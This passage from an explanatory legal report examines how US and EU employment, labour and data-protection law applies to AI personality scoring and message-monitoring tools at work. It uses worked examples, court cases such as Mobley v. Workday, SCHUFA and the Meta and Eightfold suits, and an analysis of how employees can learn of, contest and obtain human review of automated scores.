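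These rulings do not show that Workday's software discriminates. On a motion to dismiss, the court decides whether the claim would have a legal basis if everything in the complaint were true, as Bussing explains in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*. As of December 2026, nobody has tested the software's validity in court.

A court may never have to decide whether machine scores work in order to resolve the age claim. An employer accused of age discrimination through disparate impact has to show only that it relied on a "reasonable factor other than age", which is much easier than proving that a test is job-related. The race and disability claims carry the stricter standard, so they matter more to the question of validity.

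### An interview tool that rates agreeableness

Suppose an American company asks 400 women and 400 men to record video interviews, and software rates everyone's agreeableness. Women score 0.30 standard deviations higher than men on average, about the same gap GPT-4 produced for extraversion in the study by Zhang and colleagues. If the company sets a cut-off that 80 of the women pass, about 51 men will pass. The men's pass rate is then 64% of the women's, well below the four-fifths threshold, and a gap this large would rarely arise by chance. Title VII also protects men, so a rejected man could take the first step in a disparate-impact claim.

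The vendor's brochure reports a correlation of 0.83 with trained human raters, but the company needs evidence that the scores relate to the job. Even agreeableness questionnaires have an average validity of only 0.10. If the company hired all 131 people who passed and later collected their performance ratings, it would have only about a one-in-five chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.10. Unless the vendor has a large study of similar jobs, the company would probably lose at the second step.

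The company's position would be much stronger if it had instead shown that agreeable people do better in this particular job, for example in a care home. The study would have to use the software's own scores, not scores from a questionnaire.

In the EU, the rules depend first on how the software works. If it infers warmth or irritation from voices and faces, the AI Act's ban on inferring emotions at work covers it, as the Commission reads the ban, even if the inferences are valid. If it uses only the transcript, the ban probably doesn't apply, but from December 2027 the vendor would have to meet the Act's duties for high-risk systems. In either case, EU discrimination law requires an employer to justify a practice that puts one sex at a particular disadvantage.

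### A conflict detector that flags a union organiser

Suppose a warehouse employee writes in the company chat that managers are lying about overtime and invites colleagues to a meeting about forming a union. Software marks the message as hostile and sends it to HR. Hostility detectors are prone to mistaking complaints for attacks.

In the US, the National Labor Relations Act protects most private-sector employees who act together to improve their working conditions, with or without a union. It does not cover supervisors or public employees. Employers may not spy on organising, create the impression that they are doing so, or punish people for it. Scanning all messages for harassment is not by itself spying on organising, and if the software flags a message about an organising meeting, that first flag would probably be lawful. But the company risks breaking the law if HR keeps reading the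 employee's messages after learning what the meeting is about, or adds "union" to the software's search terms, because it is then watching protected activity.

A warning for "hostile tone" would also be risky. Employees can lose the law's protection by using abusive language, and the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the act, has changed its test for this more than once. But calling managers liars in a dispute over pay would rarely be enough to lose that protection. The company would also have to explain why it had not punished similar language about something else, such as a football match.

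In 2022 the general counsel of the National Labor Relations Board, its chief prosecutor, proposed treating intrusive electronic monitoring as presumptively unlawful. Her successor withdrew that memo in February 2025. The older rules against surveillance remain, but they date from a time when an employer had to send someone to watch a meeting, and they fit less well when software scans everything employees write and the employer can say it was looking for something else.

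The EU's AI Act does not ban this use outright. Its prohibition on inferring trade union membership covers only biometric data, and the draft high-risk guidelines list engagement with unions as one kind of behaviour that monitoring systems may assess. A footnote adds that such monitoring may still be unlawful under other rules. The main one is the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, which generally forbids processing data that reveals union membership. It has limited exceptions, but a database of flagged messages about a union meeting would be hard to justify under any of them. The position would be clearer if the organiser were a courier for a delivery platform, because the Platform Work Directive specifically bars platforms from processing personal data to predict whether workers will organise.

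## How an employee can learn of a score and contest it

The warehouse employee whose message about a union meeting was marked as hostile can't use any legal protection without knowing that the flag exists. Contestability is a person's practical ability to learn of a score or decision, dispute it and have it changed. A successful challenge needs five things:

1. notice that a score or flag exists
2. access to the score and the data behind it
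3. the reason it led to the decision
4. a person with the power to change the decision
5. a remedy, such as a new assessment, reinstatement or money

Someone with an independent 70% chance of getting each of these would get all five only about 17% of the time.

### Notice of monitoring and of automated decisions

Since May 2022, New York State has required private employers to give staff written notice if they monitor email or internet use. Green reports that Connecticut and Delaware have similar laws, and according to Dunham, Maine now requires employers to tell workers about surveillance tools. But an employee who knows that the company monitors email doesn't necessarily know that software rates the tone of each message. Green notes that whether New York's law covers a tool that analyses Slack messages depends on what the tool collects.

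Rules on automated employment decisions come closer to letting an employee see a score. Many have not taken effect, and some have changed repeatedly, according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026).

| Place | What the employer must disclose | Position in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New York City | Use of a scoring tool in hiring or promotion, at least ten business days beforehand | Enforced since July 2023 |
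| Illinois | Use of AI in decisions such as hiring, discipline and dismissal | In force since January 2026, but the state withdrew its draft rules on the content of the notice |
| Colorado | Use of automated technology in "consequential decisions" | Starts on 1 January 2027 |
| California (privacy rules) | Use of technology that replaces human decision-making, with a right to opt out subject to exceptions | Starts on 1 January 2027 |
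| California (SB 947) | Discipline or dismissal that relied primarily on software | Starts on 1 July 2027 |
| Connecticut | The tool's trade name, its purpose and the kinds of data it analyses | Starts on 1 October 2027 |

Colorado's new law replaces a broader 2024 law that the state postponed and then repealed in May 2026, before it took effect. The company xAI sued to block the old law and may still challenge the new one once Colorado completes its detailed rules.

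Illinois also has an older law that suits trait scoring better than most of these. Since 2020, employers that use AI to analyse applicants' video interviews have had to tell applicants beforehand how the AI works and what general types of characteristics it evaluates, and get their consent.

New York City's experience shows that requiring notice may achieve little. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that student investigators checked 391 employers and found that 18 had published the bias audit the city requires and 13 had posted a notice. The others did not necessarily break the law, because the city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that treats a personality score as one factor among several need not tell applicants about it.

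California's SB 947 has a similar weakness. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) requires a notice only if the employer "primarily relied" on software, and the employer makes that judgement first. An employee who gets no notice can't tell whether the employer used no software or considered its role minor. If someone discovers the software and a case establishes that the employer used it to make the decision, the burden of proof shifts to the employer, which has to show that it did not primarily rely on the software or that it followed the rules.

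### What the suit against Meta alleges

In July 2026, 26 current and former employees sued Meta over a layoff of about 8,000 people. *Meta sued for AI-driven layoffs targeting employees on protected leave* (Tilo, 2026) reports that they allege internal AI tools scored and ranked staff for dismissal. The alleged inputs include keystroke and activity data, performance rankings and how much each person used AI. The plaintiffs say Meta did not adjust these figures for legally protected leave, so people who had been away to recover from an illness or have a baby scored worse. *Meta employees sue on allegations company used AI to target workers* (Mion, 2026) reports that they also allege disproportionate harm to workers with disabilities.

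The suit concerns productivity, not personality, but it shows that employees can know they are monitored without knowing whether they are scored. In April, Meta had announced a program that would log staff's keystrokes and mouse clicks, saying it would use the data only to train AI models. After a petition, it let staff pause the logging for up to 30 minutes at a time or ask for an exemption (Toohey, 2026, *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt*). The complaint alleges that the program also captured messages, email and screen content. Staff knew about at least some of the monitoring but had no way to check whether it affected who lost their job.

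Meta denies the allegations and says that people, not AI, made the decisions. An employer that successfully made the same argument would also be exempt from many notice rules, which apply only when software played a large part in the decision.

The 26 plaintiffs asked the court to halt their dismissals until an independent auditor had examined the selection process. The judge declined but saw "serious questions" in the case, according to Human Resources Director's *Employee monitoring vs listening* (2026). Meta's employment agreements require individual arbitration, so each plaintiff may have to establish the same facts about the system separately.

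### Access and reasons under EU law

In the EU, employees can ask to see a score under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which entitles people to a copy of their personal data, normally within a month. Personal data includes opinions as well as facts. In *Nowak* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that an examiner's comments on an accountancy exam were the candidate's personal data. A trait score or conflict flag linked to a named employee is also an opinion about that person, even though software produced it.

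Employees may find it harder to get access to their data. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed letting organisations refuse data requests that people make for purposes other than protecting their data. Employees often request data to use in a dispute, so employers would have a new reason to object.

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions include decisions based on explicit consent and those necessary for a contract. An employer that relies on either of these exceptions must still let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

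An employer might try to avoid Article 22 by having a manager approve every result. The *SCHUFA* ruling (2023) makes that harder. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated the probability that people would repay, and a bank refused a loan to someone with a poor score. The agency argued that the bank had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. In this case, a low score led to refusal almost every time.

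By the same reasoning, a vendor of trait scores could be making automated decisions about applicants. A court would have to look at how employers use the scores. Article 22 probably applies if employers reject nearly everyone below a cut-off, but probably not if managers often hire low scorers and reject high ones.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of how the assessor had actually used the data to reach the result. A complex formula would not be enough, but an explanation of how different data would have changed the outcome might be. If a company claims that the details are a trade secret, it must show them to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

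In the study by Stevenor and colleagues, nearly every trait score rose with the number of words an applicant spoke. An explanation of this kind might therefore tell an applicant that they would have scored as more conscientious by talking more. But this right to an explanation applies only to decisions under Article 22. If a manager really weighs the score against other evidence, the applicant can still ask for the score but not necessarily for the method behind it.

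Article 86 of the AI Act should fill part of that gap by giving people a right to a clear explanation of the role a high-risk AI system played in a decision that significantly harms them, even if a human made the final choice. Article 86 was due to apply from August 2026, but the duties for high-risk employment systems don't start until December 2027, so it is doubtful whether a rejected applicant can rely on it yet.

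### The Eightfold suit and the right to dispute a report

US law has no general equivalent of the GDPR's right of access. But the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) of 1970 gives people strong rights against companies that compile reports on them for lenders or employers. An employer must tell applicants and get their permission before obtaining such a report, and must give them a copy before rejecting them because of it. The company that compiled the report must investigate disputes, usually within 30 days, and delete anything it finds inaccurate or can't verify.

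In January 2026 two applicants sued Eightfold, whose hiring platform serves more than 100 employers, alleging that it ignored these duties. According to *Kistler et al. v. Eightfold AI Inc. Complaint*, the platform combines résumés with data from other sources and gives each applicant a "Match Score" from 0 to 5 for the job. Erin Kistler, who has about 19 years of experience in product and project management, applied for two senior jobs at PayPal in December 2025 and got no interview. The complaint says she never received a copy of any report or a chance to correct it.

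The plaintiffs have to show that Eightfold's scores are "consumer reports" and that the company did not follow the rules for them, but not that the scores are biased or wrong. The FCRA's definition of a consumer report is broad and includes information on a person's "character, general reputation, personal characteristics, or mode of living".

In April, Eightfold asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the act does not apply to software that analyses information people provide for employers' internal use, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026). The main question is therefore where the data comes from. Software that an employer runs on its own application forms resembles an internal HR tool, while a company that gathers outside information on applicants resembles a background-check firm. Eightfold says that it uses data "intentionally shared by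 candidates or provided by our customers". The plaintiffs say its privacy policy lists LinkedIn and GitHub as sources.

In 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal agency, said in guidance that the act can cover algorithmic scores of workers, but the Trump administration withdrew that guidance in 2025. The judge heard arguments on the motion to dismiss on 4 August 2026 and had not ruled by early September, according to Epstein Becker Green.

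It is unclear how much Eightfold infers about personality. Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026) says the platform labels applicants with terms like "team player" or "introvert". The complaint also quotes a line in the privacy policy about inferring people's "predispositions, behavior, attitudes, intelligence, abilities, and aptitudes". That line is weaker evidence than it looks because it closely follows the definition of personal information in California's privacy law, and companies often copy such definitions into their policies.

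Even if the plaintiffs win, some people might still be unable to see their scores. The FCRA lets reporting companies leave "risk scores or predictors" out of the file they show a person on request. An applicant would have to rely on the separate rule that an employer must provide the report before rejecting someone because of it. Following that rule would be costly for a job with thousands of applicants, so employers have a strong reason to resist it.

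The case would probably not help staff whose employer scans their messages. The act excludes reports that contain only a company's first-hand dealings with a person, and an employer's chat logs are close to that. Social media screening by an outside firm is different, and in 2011 the Federal Trade Commission treated one such firm as a consumer reporting agency.

### Works councils and unions

A single employee can't easily find out how a scoring system works, but a works council, which staff elect to represent them, may be able to. In Germany, an employer needs its works council's agreement to introduce technology that can monitor staff's behaviour or performance, to use staff questionnaires, or to set general principles for assessing staff. If the employer and council disagree, a conciliation board decides. Since 2021, the council has also had the right to bring in an expert when it has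 to assess AI.

A court can strike down monitoring without any employee having to prove that a figure about them is wrong. At one insurance company, a conciliation board had approved software that continuously recorded claims handlers' progress to show who was overloaded. In 2017 the Federal Labour Court struck down the arrangement because the constant monitoring violated the employees' privacy more than its purpose justified.

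American unions have weaker rights to information. In *Detroit Edison v. NLRB* (1979), an electricity company used psychological aptitude tests to fill skilled jobs. When applicants from the plant's own workforce scored below the cut-off, their union asked for the test questions, the answer sheets and each person's score. The company supplied its validation studies and offered to release the scores of employees who consented, but it refused to hand over the questions and answer sheets. The Supreme Court sided with the company, partly because releasing the questions could make the test useless.

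The argument for secrecy has some merit for machine scores, because applicants who know what raises a score can change their behavior to get a higher one. But a union could judge a product quite well from its validation studies alone, and many vendors of trait scores have no studies of whether those scores predict later job performance.

Unions have also turned to legislation. In California they backed nine AI bills in 2026, and the governor signed seven, including limits on AI in dismissals. One supporter, Nicolle Pillion, who answers patients' phone calls at the health company Kaiser Permanente, has a hoarse voice and has struggled with software designed to score her empathy (Johnson, 2026, *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*). SB 947 lets a union give up the law's protections in a collective agreement, but only if the agreement says so clearly and itself protects workers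 from algorithmic management.

### What there is to correct

A conflict flag refers to an event, which a reviewer can investigate. The employee can show that a harsh sentence was a quotation from a customer, that the recipient had spent a week insulting them, or that the two of them joke like this every day, and the recipient can confirm or deny it. The reviewer may still get the answer wrong, and colleagues may be afraid to speak against a manager.

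A trait score gives an employee much less to contest. A reviewer can check whether the software scored the right person's recording and whether the transcript is accurate. Beyond that, an applicant who scored in the 15th percentile for agreeableness has no specific claim to deny. Friends could testify that the applicant is kind, but the score includes no report of an unkind act for them to dispute.

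In *Nowak*, the EU's Court of Justice said that a candidate can't use the right to correct data to change wrong answers after an exam. The data would be inaccurate if the examiners had mixed up two people's scripts or recorded an assessment wrongly. EU data protection authorities make a similar point in their 2018 guidelines on profiling, where a computer system puts a patient in a group likely to develop heart disease. That prediction can be statistically correct even if the patient never falls ill. The patient may add a further statement, perhaps based on a more advanced test, but can't simply have the prediction reversed.

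A second assessment would often help an applicant more than a right to correct the first. Suppose a trait score has a reliability of 0.50 and an employer rejects the lowest-scoring 20% of applicants. An applicant who scored at the 10th percentile would have about a 59% chance of passing a second interview, even with no change in personality, because part of the first low score was probably due to chance. Averaging the two scores would be fairer than counting only the better one, which would favor applicants who ask for a retest.

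A retest does not help if the method is at fault. If software scores a hoarse voice as cold, a hundred calls will produce the same low empathy score as ten. Pillion's case is easier than most because a reviewer can hear the cause in the voice. Someone whose dialect or way of pausing lowers their score may never find out. To show that the method is wrong, they would need scores and outcomes for hundreds of people, which only the vendor or a large employer has. Regulators, courts and unions are better placed to demand such data than one rejected applicant.

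### What a human reviewer can add

Human review works only if the reviewer has information that the software lacked or processed incorrectly. The detector in an earlier example flagged 1,080 message threads, of which 90 were hostile. A reviewer who sees only the flags knows that about one in 12 is right but cannot tell which. Confirming every flag would uphold false flags against 990 people, if each thread had a different author, and rejecting every flag would dismiss all 90 real cases.

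A reviewer who reads the threads and judges 90% of each kind correctly would raise the share of correct flags to 45%, the same share as with the independent second detector in that example. If the employees then give their side, and that leads to the right answer in 90% of the remaining cases, it would remove most of the remaining false accusations. That would leave 73 hostile and ten harmless threads, so 88% of the upheld flags would be right. The calculation optimistically assumes that each stage makes different mistakes from the one before, and the two stages would wrongly clear 17 of the 90 real cases.

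A reviewer who checks a trait score by watching the interview recording has the same evidence as the software and may form the same first impression. University of Georgia research on interviews found that reviewers also tend to anchor on the score when they can see it. A reviewer would do better to judge the applicant from a work sample or a structured interview before looking at the score.

Courts and regulators have begun to define what real human review involves. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered the cases of drivers whose accounts Uber had closed after its software detected signs of fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that the human role was little more than symbolic. California's privacy rules count a human as involved only if that person understands the software's output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the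 authority to change the decision.

SB 947 is looser. It requires a person to corroborate a dismissal that relied primarily on software, but the text on GovBuddy lets that person use the same data that produced the score. A reviewer can check a conflict flag this way by reading the messages, but when checking a conflict-risk score, they could count the same unverified flags again. The law also accepts managers' evaluations as corroboration, and these may not be independent if the managers had already seen the score.

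The bill history in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) shows that the final version of the California bill gives employees only "a meaningful, objective description" of their data, while an earlier draft would have given them a copy of the last 12 months of it. The final version also dropped a provision that let workers sue for damages. Enforcement now falls to the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors, and the civil penalty is $500 per violation.

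The strongest protection in SB 947 is that an employer may not use the software's output to discipline or dismiss anyone if the employer can't corroborate it or the reviewer finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. An employee therefore doesn't have to prove that a trait score is false, which is usually impossible. But the law doesn't cover hiring, so applicants rejected because of the same score don't get this protection.
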